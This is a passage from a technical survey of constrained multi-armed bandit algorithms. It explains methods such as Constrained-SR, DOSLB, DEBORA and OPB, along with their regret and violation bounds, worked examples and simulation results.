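A simpler method, Infeasible First, uses the same phases. If any surviving arm looks unsafe, the learner discards the arm with the highest average cost. Otherwise, it discards the arm with the lowest average reward. Faizal and Nair, whose learner minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, compared the two methods in simulations with budgets of up to 10,000.

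| Arms (loss, cost) | Limit | Correct choice | How fast the error falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.95), (5, 0.001), (10, 0.001) | 1 | First arm | Faster under Constrained-SR |
| (1, 0.995), (2, 1.005), (12, 0.001) | 1 | First arm | Same rate, with a somewhat lower error under Constrained-SR |
| (0.3, 0.45), (0.35, 0.45), (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.8) | 0.5 | First arm | Same rate |
| (0.3, 1.6), (0.4, 1.7), (0.2, 1.1), (0.5, 1.2) | 1 | Third arm, reported as unsafe | About the same |

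In the first problem, the first arm is the best, but its cost is only 0.05 below the limit. If its average cost after the first phase is more than 0.05 too high, it is the only arm that looks unsafe, and Infeasible First discards it. Constrained-SR instead makes the second arm the provisional leader and compares the other two with it. The first arm has a lower loss than the second and appears to exceed the limit by perhaps 0.01, so its gap is 0.01. The third arm's gap is about 1, so Constrained-SR discards the third arm and keeps testing the first.

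The best arm is therefore judged again once it has 50% more samples. Suppose each cost reading has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a budget of 1,000, the best arm looks unsafe with a probability of 5.7% after the first phase and 2.7% after the second. With a budget of 4,000, these probabilities fall to 0.078% and 0.005%. Waiting for the second phase thus reduces the probability by a factor of about two with the smaller budget and about 14 with the larger one.

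In the second problem, the best arm is even closer to the limit, but the second arm usually looks less safe than the best one. Infeasible First therefore tends to discard the second arm first, which probably explains why the error falls at the same rate under both methods.

The simulations show that Infeasible First can fail, but not how often this would matter in practice. Only one of the four problems produced a faster rate, and Faizal and Nair designed it to illustrate this weakness.

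### How close the method is to the best possible

Number the arms so that arm 1 is the best and the others follow in order of their gap from it, smallest first. Faizal and Nair prove that the error probability of Constrained-SR is at most

c(K) · exp( −βT / (H₂ · L(K)) ),

where H₂ is the largest value of i/Δ²(1, i) over the arms i = 2 to K, L(K) = ½ + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/K, β is a constant and c(K) depends only on the number of arms.

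H₂ is large when the best arm is near the limit, because no gap can exceed that arm's distance from the limit. In the first test problem, ignoring the noise scaling, both gaps are 0.05 and H₂ is 1,200. Without the limit, the gaps would be 4 and 9 and H₂ would be 0.125. By this measure, the limit makes the problem thousands of times harder, even though the other two arms have much higher losses than the best arm.

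For more than two arms, Faizal and Nair conjecture that no method's error can fall faster than exp(−dT/H₁), where d is a constant and H₁ is the sum of 1/Δ²(1, i) over all arms i other than arm 1. They explain that the proofs for unconstrained bandits don't extend to this case. If the conjecture holds, Constrained-SR is optimal up to a factor of order log K in the exponent, since H₁ is at least half of H₂.

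*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) proves an upper and a lower bound for a related problem. Each arm offers several services, like a garage that washes cars and repairs tyres, and each sample is a rating of one service. An arm is acceptable if every service's mean rating is above a threshold. The learner has to find the acceptable arm with the highest average rating across its services.

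Their method, FCSR, ranks every arm that looks unacceptable below every arm that looks acceptable, much as Infeasible First does, but it samples differently to protect the best arm. In the experiments, the learner reserved 20% of the budget and split it equally among the arms. If an arm's average was at or below the threshold, the learner kept sampling that arm until its average rose above the threshold or its reserve ran out. This gives a good arm a retest after an unlucky start. It also gives slightly unacceptable arms a chance to pass by luck, so the learner spent another 24% of the budget checking arms close to the threshold.

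In simulations with ten arms and five services each, FCSR made fewer errors than three simpler methods on three of four problems. On the fourth, where every arm was clearly acceptable, a variant of Infeasible First did better because it used no samples on extra safety tests. FCSR also did best in a test with film ratings, but the only acceptable bundle of films also had the highest average rating, so a learner that ignored the threshold could have made the same choice.

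Mukherjee and Moharir's work doesn't settle the conjecture of Faizal and Nair. The conjecture concerns every problem, whereas Mukherjee and Moharir's lower bound shows that for any given level of difficulty, some problem is hard for every method. Their two bounds also have very different constants, which make the exponents differ by a factor of 38,400 when the noise parameter is 1.

### Reporting that no arm is safe

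A fixed-budget learner may find that no arm meets the limit. In Faizal and Nair's setting, the learner recommends an arm and reports whether it is safe, and both must be right for the answer to count as correct. When no arm is safe, the learner should recommend the arm that exceeds the limit by the least and report that it is unsafe.

The learner's report is a best guess, because it only checks which side of the limit the last arm's average is on. Suppose D is the last of four arms left after 10,000 samples and its costs are always 0 or 1. There is about a 1.2% chance that its average would be at or below 0.5, in which case the learner would report an unsafe arm as safe. A user who needs stronger evidence can calculate a confidence interval for the last arm's cost. However, with 3,157 samples, the 99% Hoeffding width is 0.029, which is more than D's excess of 0.02.

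### Testing reward and safety separately

At a fixed confidence level, the learner can save samples by choosing which property of an arm to test. In Cai and Kandasamy's earlier drug example, the learner can rule out a compound by showing either that it breaks a limit or that a safe compound is more potent, and one of these may be far easier to show.

A safety-first learner establishes which arms are safe, then compares their rewards. This wastes samples on an arm whose cost is 0.01 from the limit but whose reward is 0.5 below the best. The difficulty, measured as one over the gap squared, is 10,000 for deciding whether the arm is safe and 4 for ruling it out on reward.

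A learner that puts performance first finds the arm with the highest reward, checks whether it is safe, and moves to the next one if it isn't. This wastes samples when an arm's reward is only 0.01 above the best safe arm's but the arm exceeds the safety limit by 0.4. Measured as one over the squared gap, the difficulty is 10,000 for comparing the rewards and about 6 for showing that the arm is unsafe.

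The algorithm of Cai and Kandasamy runs both kinds of test side by side. It first samples every property of every arm once, then repeats these steps:

1. Form a focus group of the surviving arms whose rewards could still be the highest.
2. Choose two arms from the group, the one with the highest average reward and the one with the highest plausible reward among the rest. Test the reward of both.
3. If either arm isn't yet certified as safe, test it against one limit, the one it seems most likely to break. This is the limit with the highest sum of average cost and an allowance for having few samples.
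4. Discard an arm if it certainly breaks a limit, or if its reward is certainly lower than that of an arm certified as safe.

If only one arm is left in the focus group, the learner tests only its safety and recommends it once it has passed the test for every limit. If the arm fails, the learner returns to the other surviving arms. Arms outside the focus group therefore stay available, but the learner tests their safety only if the leading arms fail. If every arm is found to be unsafe, the learner reports that no safe arm exists.

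Cai and Kandasamy compared the methods on three simulated problems with five arms and three limits. The table shows how many samples each method used relative to their algorithm, averaged over ten runs.

| Problem | Safety first | Performance first | All properties tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lowest-reward arm is safe | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 |
| Every arm is safe | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 |
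| Mixed types of arm | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 |

They describe their algorithm as "only slightly worse" than the best method on the first two problems. This understates the gap on the first problem, where it needed about 72% more samples than putting safety first. Its advantage is that it never did badly, and the user doesn't have to know in advance which kind of problem they have.

They also used the arthritis trial mentioned earlier, with limits of 50% on any adverse event and 25% on infections. Only the 150 mg dose meets both limits. It helped 46.5% of patients. The 75 mg dose helped 46.9%, but 61.2% of patients on it had adverse events. Separating the two doses by benefit has a difficulty of 62,500, compared with about 80 for showing that the 75 mg dose is unsafe. Cai and Kandasamy left the performance-first method out of their results graph, citing its poor performance, which the near tie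 in benefit probably explains.

As δ approaches zero, the expected number of samples provably matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. At ordinary confidence levels with several limits, the learner also has to find out which limit an unsafe arm breaks. The lower bound doesn't count the samples this takes, and the minimum number needed is an open question.

### Finding the best mixture with a fixed budget

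If the final choice can be a mixture, these methods are unsuitable because they would discard an arm like A, which is unsafe alone. Tang and colleagues adapt successive rejects to find which arms the best mixture uses. They add a virtual arm for each limit to represent the unused part of that limit. With K real arms and L limits, the learner discards one real or virtual arm in each of K − 1 rounds, leaving L + 1.

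The learner scores each arm by the highest estimated reward at any corner of the safe set that uses that arm, then discards the arm with the lowest score. For example, under a cost limit of 0.5, the arms could be A (reward 0.9, cost 0.8), B (reward 0.5, cost 0.2) and a version of C (reward 0.6, cost 0.4).

| Arm | Best safe choice that uses it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and B, each with probability ½ | 0.700 |
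| B | A and B, each with probability ½ | 0.700 |
| C | A with probability ¼ and C with probability ¾ | 0.675 |
| Virtual arm | C alone, which leaves 0.1 of the limit unused | 0.600 |

With accurate averages, the learner discards the virtual arm first, which means it treats the limit as binding. It then discards C and keeps A and B. If it had kept the virtual arm, it would have chosen a single arm and left some of the limit unused.

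Tang and colleagues also tried a score based on price-adjusted rewards, with the price estimated from the data. They show how a small error can lead this score to discard a necessary arm. Suppose the cost limit is 0.5, arm G has a reward of 0.2 and no cost, and arm H has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.52. Several other arms each have a reward of 0.84 and a cost of 0.48. The best mixture plays H about 96% of the time and G otherwise, for a reward of 0.873.

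If one of the similar arms happens to average a reward of 0.89, the mixture that looks best combines that arm with H. The estimated Lagrange multiplier then drops from 1.35 to 0.25, which leaves G 0.57 short of the best adjusted reward, further than any other arm. The learner discards G even though its averages for G and H are exactly right. Under the first score, G still scores 0.873 and the ordinary similar arms score 0.870, so the learner discards one of them instead.

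The error probability of the first method falls exponentially with the budget. The rate depends on how far the true means would have to move before another set of arms overtook the best one, or before the best arms could no longer form a safe mixture. The proof requires a unique best mixture that uses exactly L + 1 real and virtual arms, which excludes problems where the best choice is a single arm with a cost exactly at the limit. Tang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that uses the same distances, but it doesn't match the upper bound.

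In simulations with 16 arms and one limit, both scores led to fewer errors on three ordinary problems than equal sampling followed by a linear programme. On three problems built to be hard, neither score was consistently reliable, and on one of them the price-based score was barely better than equal sampling.

If the estimated costs leave no safe mixture, the learner stops and reports this. It can stop as early as the end of the first round, when the estimates are least accurate, so a false report is more likely when the best mixture is only just safe.

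### Finding the best mixture at a fixed confidence level

*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) looks for a mixture whose reward is within a small allowance of the best. Its two methods, LATS (Lagrangian Track and Stop) and LAGEX (Lagrangian Gamified Explorer), use the same stopping rule. The learner considers every set of mean rewards that would make a different mixture best, and stops when the data are strong enough to rule them all out.

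For normally distributed rewards and an allowance of zero, the evidence that mixture x is better than a rival y is

(r̂·(x − y))² / (2σ² Σ (x_a − y_a)² / N_a),

where r̂ lists the average rewards, σ² is the noise variance and N_a is the number of samples of arm a. The learner needs this figure to exceed a threshold for every neighbouring corner of the safe set. The threshold rises with the required confidence and, slowly, with the number of samples.

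In the original three-arm example, where C costs 0.5, the closest rival to the even mixture of A and B is C alone. Suppose that the costs are known, σ is 0.5 and each arm has n samples. The evidence is n/75, so reaching a threshold of 10 takes 750 samples of each arm, or 2,250 in total. If the learner takes half of its samples from C and a quarter each from A and B, it needs 2,000. The best sampling plan therefore uses C the most, although C isn't in the best mixture.

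LATS recalculates the best sampling proportions in every round and plays the arm that is furthest behind its share. LAGEX avoids solving the whole problem each round by treating it as a game in which one player gradually adjusts the proportions and the other chooses the mean rewards that are hardest to rule out. Both methods use Lagrange multipliers to account for the estimated limits.

Das and Basu's learner estimates the costs as it goes and chooses from the optimistic safe set, which they call pessimistic. They prove that a recommendation that is correct with probability 1 − δ is also safe with that probability, where "correct" means identical to the best safe mixture. When the limit is binding, a learner with finite data is very unlikely to match that mixture exactly. Its recommendation will usually exceed the limit slightly, and the allowance covers only lost reward, not this excess.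 A learner that must recommend a safe mixture could instead choose from the pessimistic safe set and give up a little reward.

Not knowing the limits raises the bounds by an amount that depends on s, the ratio of the largest to the smallest amount of room that the limits leave. As δ approaches zero, the bound for LATS is (1 + s) times the bound for known limits, which is at least double because s is at least 1. For LAGEX, s only adds a term of 2s to the bound.

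In simulations with seven arms, LAGEX needed the fewest samples of the methods that had to estimate the limits. Das and Basu also built a test from film reviews, in which the learner had to give action films at most 30% of the probability and family and drama films at least 30%. LAGEX was again the most efficient, but LATS did no better than sampling all 12 films equally.

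## Allowing small violations while learning

Often there is no separate testing period, so the learner's rewards and costs count from the first round. Under a soft constraint, the learner may exceed the limit while it learns. The methods in this section keep every arm available and estimate each arm's reward as high, and its cost as low, as the data plausibly allow. Chen and colleagues call this "doubly optimistic" play.

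### The doubly optimistic method

When the learner can mix arms, it repeats three steps:

1. Add the confidence width to each arm's average reward, and subtract it from each arm's average cost.
2. Find the optimistic safe set, which contains every mixture whose expected cost is within the limit at these lowered costs.
3. Play the mixture in this set with the highest expected reward at the raised rewards, then update the averages and widths.

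In the three-arm example, the best safe mixture plays A and B equally often. After 100 samples of each arm, if the sample averages are accurate, the learner plays A with probability 0.73. It then earns 0.09 more per round than the best safe mixture but exceeds the limit by 0.14.

As with UCB1, the learner tends to try arms with few samples, because their wide confidence intervals make them look more rewarding and, here, also safer.

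### Why regret and violation grow as √T

The proof assumes that every average is within its confidence width of the true mean. Let x be the mixture the learner plays in a given round, and let W = Σ x_a w_a be its average width.

1. The best safe mixture x* is in the optimistic safe set, which contains every truly safe mixture.
2. The learner chose x over x*, so the raised reward of x is at least that of x*. This in turn is at least the true reward of x*.
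3. The raised reward of x is at most 2W above its true reward. The learner therefore loses at most 2W of reward in this round.
4. Like every mixture in the optimistic safe set, x exceeds the limit by at most twice its average width, or 2W.

Step 4 bounds the excess in each round separately, so the sum of these bounds also limits positive violation.

An arm's width is proportional to 1/√n after n samples, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is less than 2√N. With K arms and T rounds, the sum of the widths is largest when the learner plays every arm equally often, which gives a bound proportional to √(KT). W depends on the mixture's probabilities rather than the arms actually drawn, but with high probability this changes the sum by at most order √T. Regret and positive violation are therefore both at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

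The bound has large constants. With three arms, a width of √(2 ln T / n) and a 1% allowance for unlucky draws, it is about 5,800 for 10,000 rounds, which is not useful because playing A every time would give a violation of only 3,000. For a million rounds, the bound is about 71,000, or 0.07 per round.

The proof doesn't need a safety margin or a mixture that the learner already knows to be safe.

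### DEBORA-S and replicability

DEBORA-S, Bollini and colleagues' method for soft constraints, applies doubly optimistic play in epochs. At the start of each epoch, the learner estimates the rewards and costs, forms the optimistic safe set and solves a linear programme to find a mixture of arms. It then draws each arm it plays from that mixture until some arm's sample count has doubled or it plays an arm for the first time.

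An arm's count can double at most about log₂ T times, so there are at most K⌈log₂ T⌉ epochs, or 42 with three arms and 10,000 rounds. Within an epoch, the learner uses slightly old data, but no arm has more than twice as many samples as when the epoch began, so the old widths are at most √2 times the current ones. The bounds on regret and violation grow by the same factor.

The epochs help make the method replicable, meaning that two runs will probably make the same choices. The averages differ slightly between runs, and a small difference can change the chosen mixture, so DEBORA-S rounds them. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal cells, shifts the cell boundaries by a random amount that both runs share, and replaces each average with the midpoint of its cell. If the two runs' averages are 0.296 and 0.304 and the cells are 0.1 wide, the averages round to different values only 8% of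 the time.

Replicability also depends on making few estimates. With three arms and one limit, DEBORA-S makes at most 252 estimates in 10,000 rounds, compared with 60,000 if it re-estimated everything each round. It therefore doesn't need the fixed phases and elimination steps that earlier replicable methods use.

They prove that, with high probability, regret and positive violation are each at most of order

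mK²√(KT) / (ρ − 2δ),

up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of limits, ρ is the permitted probability that two runs differ, and δ is the permitted probability that the bounds fail. They conclude that replicability costs almost nothing, but this is true only of the growth with T. With three arms, one limit, T = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives widths 12,600 times as large as Hoeffding's. Even an arm with 10,000 samples would have a width of about 300, although every cost is between 0 and 1. The optimistic safe set would contain every mixture for the whole run, and the limit would have no effect.

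Bollini and colleagues cite a proof that the regret of any replicable method must grow in proportion to 1/ρ, so some of this extra regret is unavoidable. A learner that doesn't need replicability can use ordinary averages and widths but still keep the epochs, so that it wouldn't have to solve a linear programme in every round.

### Con-LCB for single arms

If each arm must be safe on its own, the learner can apply the same principle without mixing arms. In Con-LCB (constrained lower confidence bound), by Kagrecha and colleagues, the learner first plays each arm once. In every later round, it considers only the arms whose lowest plausible cost is within the limit and plays the one with the highest plausible reward. The name refers to lower bounds because the original version minimises a loss.

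How often the learner plays a wrong arm depends on how that arm can be ruled out. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected number of plays over T rounds is at most 2 ln(2T²)/Δ² plus a small constant, where Δ is the relevant gap. The table gives this bound for a million rounds and a cost limit of 0.5, when the best safe arm is S (reward 0.6, cost 0.3).

| Arm | Reward | Cost | Type | Gap used | Most expected plays |
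|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 | Within the limit | Inferior safe arm | Reward, 0.1 | 5,670 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.52 | Deceiver | Cost, 0.02 | 141,600 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.55 | Inferior unsafe arm | Reward, 0.3 | 634 |

The learner therefore plays S at least 85% of the time on average. D accounts for nearly all the wrong plays, but each one exceeds the limit by only 0.02, so together they add at most about 2,800 to the violation. The earlier lower bound of roughly 17,000 plays of D is about an eighth of the upper bound on plays of D.

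Kagrecha and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that keeps the number of wrong plays low on all problems. In long runs, such a method must play each wrong arm at least about (ln T)/η times. Here η is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. It measures how far the arm's distribution is from the nearest one that would make it the best safe arm. For D to become the best safe arm, only its cost would have to change. For E, the reward would have to rise above 0.6 while the cost stayed within the limit.

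A limit can thus make an inferior safe arm easier to rule out if the changes that would raise its reward would also make it unsafe. The upper bounds don't reflect this, because the proof treats the two estimates separately. Kagrecha and colleagues give the full proofs for a version that limits the average loss in the worst outcomes and say that the analysis of Con-LCB is nearly identical.

### When no arm is safe

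Con-LCB also works when no arm meets every limit. The user ranks the limits by importance in advance, and the learner relaxes them one at a time, starting with the least important, until at least one arm could meet the remaining limits. Suppose a clinic limits both price and side effects and considers side effects more important. If no treatment meets both limits, the learner looks for the cheapest one that meets the side-effect limit. If none meets the side-effect limit, it looks for the treatment with the fewest side effects.

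At the end of the run, the learner reports whether a safe arm exists. With one limit, the probability of reporting none when one exists is at most 1/T. The probability of reporting one when none exists is at most K/T, but only if the run is long enough to rule out every arm. If D and F were the only arms, ruling out both would take about 142,000 rounds.

These errors shrink much more slowly than those of Constrained-SR, whose error probability falls exponentially with the number of samples. Kagrecha and colleagues prove that a learner with low regret on every problem can't achieve an exponential rate for both kinds of error. Such a learner rarely plays an arm that looks inferior, so it collects little evidence about whether that arm is safe.

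### Why regret can be much smaller than violation

The proof for mixtures gives regret and violation the same upper bound, but a doubly optimistic learner's regret is usually much lower than that bound, and it was negative in the three-arm example.

This happens whenever the learner mixes A and B up to the estimated limit and the confidence intervals hold. The lowered costs are never above the true costs, so the learner plays A with probability at least ½ and earns at least 0.7. It can lose reward only when it uses the wrong arms, such as C or B alone. These mistakes become rare once the intervals are narrow enough to tell the arms apart.

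The violation keeps growing because the learner can only estimate the probability with which it may play A. After t rounds, this estimate is still uncertain by order 1/√t, and the learner uses the highest plausible value. Adding 1/√t over T rounds gives about 2√T. Con-LCB's regret and violation can both be logarithmic because it only has to identify the right arm, not tune a probability.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for linear bandits, where the learner chooses actions from a continuous d-dimensional set. Their method, DOSLB (doubly-optimistic safe linear bandit), estimates the unknown reward and limits by least squares, then plays the action with the highest plausible reward among those that could be safe.

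The best action is at a corner of the safe region, where at least d limits hold with equality. The analysis concerns how long the learner could confuse this corner with another. In the paper's example, an action is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and its reward is x₁ + 2x₂. The learner knows that x₁ can't exceed 1 and that x₂ must be between 0 and x₁, but it doesn't know that x₂ must also be at most ½. The best action is (1, ½), with a reward of 2.

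One rival is the corner (½, ½), which earns 1.5. If the estimates are off by e, the learner may believe it can move along the edge to (½ + e, ½ + e), which earns 3e more, and may also overestimate the reward by e. It can therefore prefer this corner only if 4e is at least 0.5, which means e is at least ⅛. Another rival, (1, 1), exceeds the unknown limit by ½, so the learner can choose it only if e is at least ½. The gap of the problem is the smallest of these thresholds over all the rivals, here ⅛.

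The main result requires a unique best action, and any d limits that hold with equality there must determine it exactly. With high probability, and up to constants:

- the learner uses a wrong corner in at most d² log² T / gap² rounds
- the regret is at most d² log² T / gap, even if gains in some rounds can't offset losses in others
- the positive violation is at most d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

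The lower bound of order √T described earlier applies to the larger of regret and violation. DOSLB matches it, with regret that grows only as log² T and violation that grows as √T. If excesses below a fixed tolerance don't count, its violation also grows only as log² T. The same is true without a tolerance if the learner chooses from a finite list of actions.

### Simulations against a pessimistic method

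Chen and colleagues simulated the two-dimensional example 30 times, with 10,000 rounds in each run. They compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS, a pessimistic method that plays only actions it can certify as safe. They started Safe-LTS from (0, 0), a point known to be safe.

| | DOSLB | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost, average | Below zero | Over 7,000 |
| Net violation, average | About 800 | About −3,000 |

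The best action earns 20,000 over the run, so Safe-LTS lost more than a third of the available reward. On average, it stayed about 0.3 below the limit of 0.5. DOSLB exceeded the limit by about 0.08 per round. In most runs it used a wrong corner fewer than 100 times, and the violation above a tolerance of 0.05 had almost stopped growing after about 5,000 rounds.

Raising the limit by one unit would increase the best reward by two, so we can value DOSLB's violation at about 1,600 units of reward. By this measure, DOSLB did much better than Safe-LTS. But someone who needs every action to be safe can't trade violations for reward, and the comparison covers only one small problem and one pessimistic method.

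DOSLB is also slow when there are many unknown limits. The implementation solves (2d)^(U+1) optimisation problems in every round, where d is the number of dimensions and U is the number of unknown limits. That is 16 problems in the example, but 64 million with ten dimensions and five unknown limits.

### Favouring reward or compliance

The learner can reduce violation by being pessimistic about the constraint, but this increases regret. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, study both choices in a problem where every arm must earn a minimum average reward. In their example, users of a film platform pick a category, and the platform recommends a film from one of several providers. The platform tries to maximise total revenue while ensuring that each provider earns enough to stay.

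The two methods, OLP (optimistic linear programming) and OPLP (optimistic-pessimistic linear programming), both use raised reward estimates in the objective. OLP also uses them to check the minimums, while OPLP uses lowered estimates for that check.

Suppose there is only one category. Provider P earns 0.5 per recommendation and needs an average of 0.1 per round, while provider Q earns 0.8 and easily meets its minimum. The platform should recommend P's films 20% of the time. If the averages are accurate and the width for P is 0.1, the two methods choose different shares.

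| Reward assumed for P | P's share | P's revenue per round | Total revenue per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (OLP) | 16.7% | 0.083 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 (true value) | 20% | 0.100 | 0.740 |
| 0.4 (OPLP) | 25% | 0.125 | 0.725 |

OLP earns more in total but leaves P short of its minimum. OPLP gives P more than it needs and loses revenue.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that OLP's regret is at most of order log² T and its violation at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For OPLP, the two bounds are swapped. Both regret and violation count only shortfalls. If every provider earns more than its minimum under the best policy, OLP's violation is also of order log² T, because the learner doesn't have to keep any provider's earnings exactly at the minimum. The results assume that the learner knows how often users pick each category.

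They also show that, for any method and any sufficiently long run, the sum of regret and violation is at least of order √T on at least one of a group of very similar problems.

With a single category, the platform must recommend every provider regularly to meet the minimums, so it learns about all of them without extra exploration. Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that earlier work used this to keep regret bounded by a constant, however long the run. With several categories, a provider can reach its minimum in one category and never appear in another, so the platform has to use some recommendations for exploration. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give an example with three providers and three categories in which regret must grow at least as fast as log T for any method that performs well on all such problems.

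OPLP doesn't guarantee that every provider earns its minimum in every round. At the start, the lowered rewards may be so low that no policy appears to meet all the minimums, in which case the learner uses OLP's raised rewards instead. The smaller the safety margin, the longer this can last, and the bound on violation grows as one over the square of the margin.

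## Staying within the limit in every round

A doubly optimistic learner exceeds the limit most in its early rounds, when it has the least data on costs. A hard constraint rules this out, so the learner has to start from a mixture of arms known to be safe and learn about the others by raising their probabilities a little at a time.

### What the learner must know in advance

Suppose there are two arms and a limit of 0.4 on the expected cost in each round. One arm has a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 1, but the learner doesn't know which. Any mixture it picks for the first round gives at least one arm a probability of ½ or more. If that arm is the one with a cost of 1, the expected cost is at least 0.5, so no first choice is guaranteed to stay within the limit.

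*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* cites a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that a learner without further knowledge can't achieve sublinear regret while staying safe in every round, even in simple bandit problems. The usual assumption is that the learner already knows a mixture of actions that stays within the limits by some margin. The paper considers this realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" option that breaks no limit.

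The learner needs a known mixture whose cost is below the limit by some margin. If the cost were exactly at the limit, the learner could play the mixture safely, but adding any arm that might cost more could break the limit. The learner also needs to know how much margin it can use, and an upper bound on the mixture's cost is enough for this. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) assumes such a bound. If the limit is 0.5 and the learner knows only that the mixture costs at most 0.3, it can use a margin of 0.2, even if the true margin is larger.

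Pacchiano and colleagues also cover the case where the learner knows that an arm is safe but doesn't know its cost. The learner plays only this arm until the data establish a margin between its cost and the limit. If the true margin is m, this takes between 16 ln T / m² and 64 ln T / m² rounds in a run of T rounds, as long as the confidence intervals hold. For a margin of 0.3 and a run of 10,000 rounds, that is between about 1,640 and 6,550 rounds. If the safe arm has a low reward, these rounds add to the learner's regret.

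### How much of an unknown arm to add

Let α be the limit and α − m the cost of the known safe mixture, so that m is its margin. The learner wants to try a candidate, which may be an arm or another mixture, and the candidate's cost may be as high as U. If the learner puts weight σ on the safe mixture and 1 − σ on the candidate, the expected cost is at most

σ(α − m) + (1 − σ)U.

This is within the limit if σ(U − α + m) ≥ U − α, so the smallest safe weight is

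σ = (U − α) / (U − α + m).

If U is at or below the limit, the learner can play the candidate alone. If there are several limits, it calculates a weight for each and uses the largest.

In the three-arm example, the limit is 0.5 and the best safe mixture is to play A (reward 0.9, cost 0.8) and B (reward 0.5, cost 0.2) equally often. Suppose the learner knows B's cost, which is below the limit by a margin of 0.3, and A is the candidate.

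| Highest plausible cost of A | Weight on B | Weight on A | True expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no data) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.457 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 (the true cost) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

In the first round, the learner plays A with probability 0.375, although A is unsafe alone and the learner has no data on it. Each play of A adds a cost sample, which lowers U and raises A's share. With 99% intervals and accurate averages, U reaches 0.9 after 265 samples of A, or about 660 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses about 140 in reward compared with the best safe mixture, whereas it would lose 2,000 if it played only B.

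The learner explores more slowly when the margin is small. If B's cost were 0.45, the margin would be 0.05 and the learner could initially choose A with a probability of only 9%.

### DEBORA-H

DEBORA-H, the version of DEBORA that Bollini and colleagues designed for hard constraints, applies this rule at the start of each epoch.

1. Choose a candidate mixture as DEBORA-S does, with optimistic rewards and costs.
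2. Calculate the highest plausible cost of the candidate for each limit, counting anything above 1 as 1.
3. If all of these are within the limits, play the candidate. Otherwise, mix it with the known safe mixture, using the weight derived above.

The learner has no data before the first epoch, so it takes the highest cost to be 1. Bollini and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the learner knows the mixture with the largest possible margin, which is B alone in the three-arm example. They note that the results extend to any mixture strictly below the limits.

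The paper defines one symbol in its rule as the safe mixture's cost, but the formula for the weight is correct only if that symbol stands for the margin. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the safe mixture costs 0.4, leaving a margin of 0.1. With no data on the candidate, the correct weight on the safe mixture is 0.83. An implementation that uses the cost instead gives a weight of 0.56, and the expected cost could then reach 0.67.

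The regret bound is DEBORA-S's bound divided by the margin, plus a term that doesn't depend on T. The algorithm shares DEBORA-S's practical weakness, because replicable estimates need very wide intervals. With three arms, one limit, 10,000 rounds and the settings used earlier for DEBORA-S, an arm's interval would still have a width of about 96 after 10,000 samples. The highest plausible cost would stay at 1 for the whole run, so the learner would keep a weight of 0.625 on B and never earn more than 0.65 per round.

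### OPLB and its larger reward bonus

DEBORA-H chooses a candidate that may be unsafe and then dilutes it. OPLB (optimistic pessimistic linear bandit), by Pacchiano and colleagues, plays the mixture in the pessimistic safe set that has the highest plausible reward.

As explained earlier, this set leaves out the best safe mixture when the limit is binding, which breaks the usual regret proof. To repair it, Pacchiano and colleagues enlarge the bonus that the learner adds to each estimated reward, so that the plausible reward of its choice is still at least the true reward of the best safe mixture. An ordinary bonus is one confidence width. Theirs is k widths, with

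k = 1 + 2/m.

The mixing rule explains this number. Let r* be the reward of the best safe mixture and W its average width.

1. The best safe mixture costs at most α, so its highest plausible cost is at most α + 2W. The learner could therefore play it with probability m/(m + 2W) and the known safe arm otherwise, and this diluted mixture is in the pessimistic set.
2. The estimated reward of the best mixture may be one width too low, which leaves k − 1 widths of the bonus. The plausible reward of the diluted mixture is therefore at least (r* + (k − 1)W) · m/(m + 2W).
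3. This is at least r* whenever (k − 1)m ≥ 2r*. Rewards are at most 1, so k = 1 + 2/m is large enough.

The enlarged bonus makes up for the reward lost to dilution, so the diluted mixture's plausible reward is at least r*. The mixture that OPLB plays has a plausible reward at least as high as the diluted mixture's, so its plausible reward is also at least r*.

Staying within the limit in every round requires more exploration. In the three-arm example, the bonus is 7.7 widths with a margin of 0.3 and would be 41 widths with a margin of 0.05. The regret bound grows by about the same factor. It is of order d√T/m when costs and rewards depend linearly on d features. For K unrelated arms, a simpler version called OPB (optimistic pessimistic bandit) has a bound of order √(KT)/m. Both bounds leave out logarithmic factors.

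These bounds are more informative about how fast regret grows than about how large it is. With three arms, a margin of 0.3 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound on OPB's regret after a million rounds is roughly half a million, whereas playing only B would give a regret of 200,000.

Pacchiano and colleagues simulated OPB on four arms with yes-or-no rewards and costs, averaging ten runs for each limit.

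| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (known to be safe) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

OPB kept within the limit and approached the best achievable reward, but its regret rose as the researchers lowered the limit towards 0.2. They attribute this to the shrinking margin, which here equals the limit because the safe arm uses none of it. Lowering the limit also affects whether OPB can certify arm 4, the best arm, as safe by itself. With enough data, it can do so at any limit above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the pessimistic set is likely to exclude playing arm 4 alone however much data the learner has. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the extra regret comes from the margin.

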